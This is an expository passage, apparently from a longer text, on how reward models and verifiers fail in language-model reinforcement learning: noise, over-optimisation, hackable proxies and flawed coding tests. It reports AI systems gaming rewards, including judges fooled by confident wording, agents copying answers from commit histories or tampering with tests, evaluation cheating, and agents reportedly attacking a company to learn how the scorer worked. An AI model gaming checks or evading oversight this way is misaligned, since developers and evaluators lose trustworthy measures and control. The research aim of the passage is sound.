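Reward models give scores on a fine scale, so exact ties are rare, but near ties can slow training in a similar way. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. They measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward on the same prompt.

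One reward model might give three drafts 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the drafts in the same order, so they are equally accurate on these drafts, but the variance of the first set of scores is 1,600 times lower. Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the variance. In this example, that minimum time would be about twelve times longer with the first model. When the variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly either.

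The variance in reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate excellent essays from good ones, but a policy that writes only poor essays will learn little from it if they all score about the same. The same reward model can therefore be effective for training one policy and ineffective for another.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained copies of the policy on ArmoRM's scores, on five reward models trained on its preferences, and on a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. This last version was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.111. The five learned models ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's outputs correctly, but their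 variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630.

The true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to optimise, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

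Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains on its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much.

The main experiment trained its policies with RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so it would assign the same advantages to scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 as to scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This prevents closely spaced scores from producing small advantages, but it also magnifies noise. If a judge's score for the same draft varies by 0.02 between readings, the order of the first three scores is largely due to chance, yet GRPO would still give them advantages as large as those for the widely spaced scores.

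### Training with deliberately corrupted verifiers

Several teams have tested the effect of noise by deliberately corrupting the verdicts of a reliable verifier. Rad and colleagues did this with Python problems that have automated tests. They flipped the verdict on each rollout independently at chosen rates, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

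| TPR − FPR | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The second row has the same error rates as the worked example above, and training kept 5.8 of the 8.0 points that a clean verifier gave. The two rows at 0.3 fit the earlier point about false positives. At a success rate of 12.8%, the formula implies about 3.7 times as many samples for a verifier that only rejects correct answers and 19 times as many for one that only accepts wrong ones. In the last row, the verifier was slightly more likely to accept wrong answers than correct ones, and the model lost nearly all its ability. (Rad and colleagues suspect that answers cut off for length also contributed to the collapse.)

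Their title refers to a prediction that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. In theory, as long as TPR − FPR is positive, training should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a clean verifier. The noisy runs improved but were still behind when training stopped, so it's unclear whether they would have caught up. A developer with a fixed budget may also care more about how fast a model learns than about the accuracy it would eventually reach.

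Plesner and colleagues report much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and, in their main experiment, inverted all the test results for a group of 16 rollouts together, with a fixed probability. Near the end of training, the average score was within one percentage point of clean training at every noise rate up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. The runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly three points. Performance fell sharply at higher noise rates. The best scores averaged 0.900 with a clean verifier, 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%.

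At 50% noise the test results carry no information, yet the model still improved on its untrained score of 0.487 because a penalty for failing to produce a code block stayed in place throughout. Some of the gains at other noise levels may also come from learning the format.

Inverting a whole group's rewards is a gentle kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so at a noise rate of *n*, the advantages shrink on average to 1 − 2*n* times their original size. But it doesn't shuffle the rollouts relative to one another, and a tied group stays tied, so it can't create false contrasts between equally bad answers. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted rollouts independently at a 10% rate, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group noise at the same rate. Corrupting individual test results gave 0.854. Each independent kind of noise had only two runs, but a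 second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

This helps explain the disagreement with Rad and colleagues. Whole-group noise at 15% also gives a TPR − FPR of 0.7, but Plesner's model lost only about 2% of its improvement under it, while Rad's lost more than a quarter. The experiments also differed in the difficulty of the problems, the form of the reward and the length of training, so the kind of noise is probably only part of the explanation.

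Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with a clean verifier and to 60.3% with 30% noise. They ran each setting only once, so the 0.3-point gap could easily be chance.

Their noise was also temporary. The verifier could misjudge a problem once and score it correctly the next time, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key is wrong every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied these lasting errors. Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well from data with entirely wrong labels, but Zhu and Kang found that some of those labels were correct. After they removed the correct labels, models trained on the remaining data did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than models trained on clean data. In a task that involves writing database queries,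 real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than basic GRPO.

These results are compatible with Plesner's. Training can average out errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not errors that repeat, so a verifier's error rate alone doesn't determine how useful it will be for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, that real model judges' agreement with a stronger judge did not reliably predict which was best for training, although very weak judges could do harm.

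### Errors that follow a feature of the answer

Reward errors are most harmful when they depend on something the policy can control, such as the length of an answer or how confident it sounds. The verifier described earlier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a confident tone raised its acceptance of wrong answers to 60%, a model that is right 10% of the time could raise its average reward from 0.27 to 0.63 by adopting that tone, without becoming more accurate. To earn 0.63 without the confident tone, it would have to be right 61% of the time.

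The policy gradient reinforces both ways of earning reward alike, and a change of tone is usually much easier to learn. More samples average out random errors, but they make this problem worse. They give a more precise estimate of the reward for sounding confident, so the policy moves towards a confident tone more reliably. Once every answer sounds confident, the verifier is also less informative about correctness. TPR − FPR falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the trainer needs about 29 times as many samples as with a perfect verifier, up from 4.5 times.

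The 60% in this example is realistic. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy can learn to open every answer with that sentence.

Cai and colleagues also trained a small maths model using a verifier whose errors depended on the answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in the standard format but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals, and accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. TPR − FPR was positive for both types of format, so a theory of purely random error would predict improvement. Instead, the model's average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it.

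With the corrections, the score rose to over 31%, so the rewards still contained plenty of useful information. The errors in the uncorrected run were both tied to format and permanent. Either property could have lowered the score, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline with a real judge, a small language model (Qwen3 4B) that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test, instead of running the tests. It recognised over 90% of the passes but approved many failures. The policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This does not prove that the policy had found a particular weakness in the judge, because it was a single run and the judge's scores came from the training problems while the real tests came from held-out ones. With a 30-billion-parameter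 judge from the same family, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 achieved by training on the real tests.

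## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard

The falling test scores in Plesner and colleagues' run with the small model judge are an example of *over-optimisation*, in which training continues past the point where a rising proxy reward still raises the true reward. Over-optimisation often involves reward hacking and is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

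When the proxy and the true reward are the same, as in Go, there is no point at which improving the proxy starts to lower the true reward, so a developer can train for as long as the policy improves. With a complex reward, the developer has to decide when to stop, usually without being able to measure the true reward.

### Why an accurate ranking can fail at the top

Suppose a reward model's score for an essay is the essay's true quality plus an independent random error, and both vary equally. The score then orders 75% of random pairs correctly. But an essay with a very high score is probably both good and lucky. If true quality and error each average zero and follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an essay with score $c$ is

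$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is quality and $Z$ is error. Here an essay that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. This kind of error wastes half the effort, but true quality still rises with the score, so it can't explain a fall.

Optimising an imperfect reward makes the true quality of outputs fall only if the reward's errors get worse at the extremes. Suppose one output in a thousand is terrible but scores higher than all the others. Such outputs appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so they barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy. But a trainer who samples 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a terrible output 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning also makes these outputs more common, because it reinforces whatever scores highest.

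Reward models learn errors like this from patterns in their training data. If longer answers are usually better in the data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

A proxy's errors matter most when they affect the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses proxies that distort the true reward for different outputs. When the distortion affects the best outputs, the policy's win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence from its starting point, then collapse as the policy moves further away. A proxy that ranks the best outputs correctly can guide training well even if it gets the worst ones wrong.

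### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy reward is optimised harder. Like Razin and colleagues, they used an existing reward model in place of human judges. This model had 6 billion parameters, and they called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

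They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-*n* selection samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

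The constant $a$ determines how quickly the reward rises at first, and $b$ determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own constants.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several shapes, so a good fit to the original data is not surprising. The best-of-*n* formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000 and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy.

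With the invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$. It reaches zero when $d = e$, at a KL of $e^2$, or about 7.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The true reward returns to its starting value when $\log d = 2$, at a KL of $e^4$, or about 54.6 nats.

| KL divergence, in nats | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
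| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The first nat of optimisation brings almost three quarters of the possible gain. By 100 nats, the policy is worse than the original, even though the proxy reward may have risen throughout.

Larger reward models delayed the fall. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

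More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL.

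The curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times higher, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

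The gold model's labels in this experiment were correct by definition, but human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Proxies trained on human labels can therefore go wrong in ways that these curves do not show.

### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy can be safe however hard the policy optimises it. They call two rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, since switching from one policy to the other could then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

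"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a person who wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must choose a definite set of rooms.

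Even that proxy fails if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9, but cleans almost twice as many rooms on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training.

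A proxy reward can rank every individual output correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose the true reward gives three answers 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.4 and 1, so both put the answers in the same order. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average true reward of 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for a policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each. Under the proxy, the first policy averages only 0.4 and the second still averages 0.5.

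The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. It covers every possible policy, regardless of which ones training will visit, so a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of bizarre policies in opposite orders. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs of reward functions exist. The theorem therefore shows that a complete guarantee against hacking is almost never available, but not that a given training run will go wrong.

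*Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a 2024 paper of the same name, considers the path that training takes. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy direction raises both rewards. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, because no policy can take an action more than 100% of the time. To keep raising the proxy reward, the path must then follow the face, which may lower the true reward.

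In a simplified case, a model's answers vary only in accuracy and confident wording. The proxy reward is accuracy plus confidence, and the true reward is accuracy minus half of confidence. Training raises accuracy and confidence together until both reach 1, the maximum for accuracy. The proxy reward is then 2 and the true reward is 0.5. After that, only confidence can rise. When it reaches 3, the proxy reward has doubled to 4 and the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

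The geometric account assumes a fixed environment with finitely many situations and actions, and training that always takes the steepest path up the proxy. One commenter objected that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in new situations, not proxies slightly off everywhere. For example, when the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began farming snakes. One of the researchers replied that their measure weights all situations equally, so it treats rewards that agree only in familiar situations as far apart. Another commenter pointed out that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent through the solid used in the geometric account.

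### Why complex values are more exposed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxy rewards that leave out some of what people value. In its model, people value several attributes of the world but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually reduces another. An optimiser rewarded for only some attributes can always gain by taking resources from the rest.

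Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They reward only the first two because the others are hard to measure. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 2 and the last two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when every attribute is 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.1 and the others reach zero.

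Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Increasing any attribute must add value and use more resources, and extreme trade-offs between attributes must be either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far, and the optimiser must push the proxy to its limit. Diminishing returns make the condition on trade-offs more likely to hold. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

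The more attributes people value, the more a proxy is likely to leave out. With the same formula for resources, optimising a proxy that covers two of four equally valued attributes gives 71% of the best possible total, compared with 32% when it covers two of twenty.

A proxy that includes every attribute has more chances to score one incorrectly. If a reward model has an independent 95% chance of scoring each of twenty attributes correctly even in extreme cases, it has only a 36% chance of scoring them all correctly. Testing on ordinary outputs may not reveal a weakness, because small mistakes on different attributes partly cancel out, but the policy can exploit even a single weakness during training. A simple reward that stands in for a complex goal can leave out even more attributes, so being easy to compute doesn't protect it from exploitation.

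Human judgements also mix what people want with what they think leads to it. A reader may prefer an answer with citations because citations usually go with accuracy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can lead to behaviour that serves people's actual goals very badly.

In their example, an agent has to pass through a penalised intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000, the intermediate state gives −1 and the wait averages 100 time steps. An agent that keeps reaching the goal earns about 9.8 per time step. Now suppose the proxy mistakenly gives 50 for being in the intermediate state. The agent can earn a proxy reward of 50 per time step by staying there forever, while its true reward is −1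 per time step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons of single steps, and people who choose according to where each step leads. Their result about slight errors applies only to the three-state example. They expect the problem wherever valuable outcomes are rare and steps towards them are easy to repeat, but have not proved this in general.

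### Staying close to the starting policy

The most common remedy is a KL penalty. The trainer subtracts a multiple of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ from the reward for each output, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Outputs that have become much more likely therefore receive less reward. This keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind on which the reward model is most accurate.

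The penalty can make training more stable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with a method that rewards varied outputs but does not keep the policy close to its starting point. At the same learning rate, that method over-optimised, while training with the penalty remained stable.

But limiting how far a model can change also limits how much it can improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, notes that a heavy penalty can slow gains in true performance as well as in proxy scores. A strong penalty for departing from human play would presumably also have made AlphaGo less likely to choose Move 37.

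KL divergence can also fail to warn of a problem, because a small, targeted change to the model can do a lot of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was only about 0.007. Training software often averages KL per token, so this figure may not be comparable with Gao's, but a limit of a few nats on the same scale would not have stopped the decline. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

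Early stopping avoids the fall if the developer knows where the peak is. The developer can find it by having people judge a sample of outputs at intervals, which takes much less work than having them score every rollout. The method in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* provably stops before the true reward can fall, given a limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. That angle is hard to estimate, and according to the post, the method can give up quite a lot of reward. One commenter suspected that it would stop too early to be useful, because it has to guard against every true reward within the limit.

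### Using several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use either the average or the lowest of their scores. With the lowest score, a method called worst-case optimisation, a bad output gets a high reward only if every model overrates it. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from data in which longer answers were better, they may all overrate length.

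Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried both methods with small language models. Averaging the scores did not significantly improve on using only the latest reward model. Ensembles and worst-case optimisation both did much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Every model must score every rollout, so scoring takes more computation as models are added. Worst-case optimisation may also penalise a good but unusual output because one model scores it too low.

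### Collecting new labels during training

As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the reward model's training data. A developer can respond by collecting judgements on the new outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round and that the distances add up across rounds. Dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds would then raise the final reward by $b\,d\log k$. In the worked example, the reward had fallen back to its starting value by the time the policy reached 54.6 nats. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give a reward of about 5.1, nearly four times the single-round peak.

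Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, every method of combining the old and new labels kept the gold reward positive at high KL. But some over-optimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round. In their most reliable set-up, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from its original state each round, so the results are not a direct test of Gao's formula.

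People have to label new data in each round. The best results came from training the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so each round takes more computation than the last. Restarting the policy also discards earlier progress, but continuing from an over-optimised policy was worse, because the policy did not recover when Wolf and colleagues tried it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can also guarantee improvement, up to a point, by repeatedly updating the proxy during training to cover the attributes that currently matter most. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Human attention would then limit the speed of training, whereas training on maths answers checked by a program has no such limit.

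### Do the curves hold for newer models?

Later experiments have often found the same rise and fall but tested the exact formulas less thoroughly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

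Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how much data a proxy needs, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clear formula. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm limits the gain. A developer should therefore raise the KL limit in line with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a lower limit misses possible gains and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

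Because of the logarithm, extra data helps less and less. With $p = 1$ and enough KL, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. Doubling the limit would take around eight trillion comparisons. A program that correctly scores every new rollout does not depend on a fixed set of comparisons, so only the limit on KL would remain. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

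To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward rose almost exactly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm 99.0%, and a straight line only 57%, so the data do not clearly favour the first formula over the plain logarithm. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

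These tests used best-of-*n* selection and a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. *APLOT* (2025) also used best-of-*n* selection, with proxies based on Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that the gold score for its own reward model kept rising throughout the tested range. But best-of-*n* covers only a small range of KL, reaching about 10 nats even at *n* = 60,000, so the score could still fall at higher KL.

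The safe amount of KL also seems to vary more between models than Gao's results suggested. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* found that, without a KL penalty, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL values that did not immediately cause a collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. A developer therefore can't safely copy a stopping point from one model to another. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

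## Why an easy-to-measure reward can still miss the goal

The policies in Gao's and Wolf's experiments exploited reward models, but a policy can also exploit a reward computed by a short program. A simple reward makes the score easier to raise, but whether people get what they want depends on how closely the score matches the goal.

In Go, the reward matches the goal exactly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, where the score is just as easy to compute but matches the goal poorly. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal. The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time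 they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

The score was accurate and the policy optimised it well, so more training would presumably only have made the policy better at circling.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a case of reward shaping, in which a designer rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it rewards only changes in some measure of the current situation. If the boat gained points for getting closer to the finish and lost as many for moving away, a full circle would bring no net gain. That works for a race because distance to the finish is easy to measure, but it is much less obvious how to measure how far a half-written program is from good software.

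### Tests that stand in for working software

In coding, the reward matches the goal less closely than in Go, but more closely than in the boat race. Tests check part of what people want from a program, and maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed them. Two OpenAI audits found that good work also often fails tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description leaves out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that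 uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. One problem's tests check the fixes for three bugs, although its description mentions only one.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the true share may be higher because the other 362 problems were not audited.

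Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so the score rewarded it for having seen the original fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. An independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives a lower figure of 15% to 24%, but counts only unsolvable tasks, not those with tests too easy to pass.

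The best pass rate on the public tasks is 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The model may have passed others by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

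Developers build training tasks in much the same way, from past changes to open-source projects, so the same flaws can end up in the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, gives examples. One task's entire description is "do-while loop", but its tests also require several unmentioned operators. Another task has a test that expects the original programmer's typing error.

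### Programs that compare answers

A checker that compares maths answers with a key can also be wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Rejecting a rewritten answer is therefore a definite mistake, and nobody has to adjudicate. The checkers gave 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers. The table shows how often each checker accepted equivalent answers in the forms it was designed to handle.

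| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic checks | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not process |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

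The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and their results differed on 49.9% of the answers. With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, but it also accepted some wrong ones. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests it accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards and none below. This error would never arise in training on small numbers but might arise constantly in training on counting problems with large answers.

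Xin didn't train any models, and real models don't produce these variants equally often, so the percentages don't show how much learning a developer would lose. Many of the failures are also easy to fix. For example, one line of code can remove a trailing full stop before the comparison.

Even a perfect checker would leave the reasoning unscored. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the effect of such an omission in a task where a policy makes a decision and cites reasons, and where an exact reward is available for comparison. A verifier that scored only the decision, without error, ranked the worse of two texts higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. A verifier that also scored the reasons, but with a 15% error rate in extracting them from the text, ranked the worse one higher only 14.3% of the time. The exact reward gives weight to reasons by design, so other tasks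 could show a smaller difference.

### Scores that depend on what counts as cheating

As policies become more capable, they can pass a test in ways its designers did not foresee. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

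| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A program can check whether each task passed, but someone has to decide which passes should count, and that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

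In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

### Four rewards for coding agents

The Qwen Team's paper is the most detailed account so far of how rewards for coding agents fail in training. The team wants a reward that is practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user intended, and robust when a policy optimises against it. The team argues that existing verifiers usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover little of the user's intent. Model judges scale well and are faithful, but a policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to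 use at scale.

The team used tests to judge bug fixes. It had removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Rollouts where the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average, though agents may have tried this more often on hard tasks.

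The team then added a monitor that reviews each rollout's commands, file edits and network use, and penalises suspicious shortcuts. The table shows average results on three benchmarks for training with and without the monitor. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of rollouts | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
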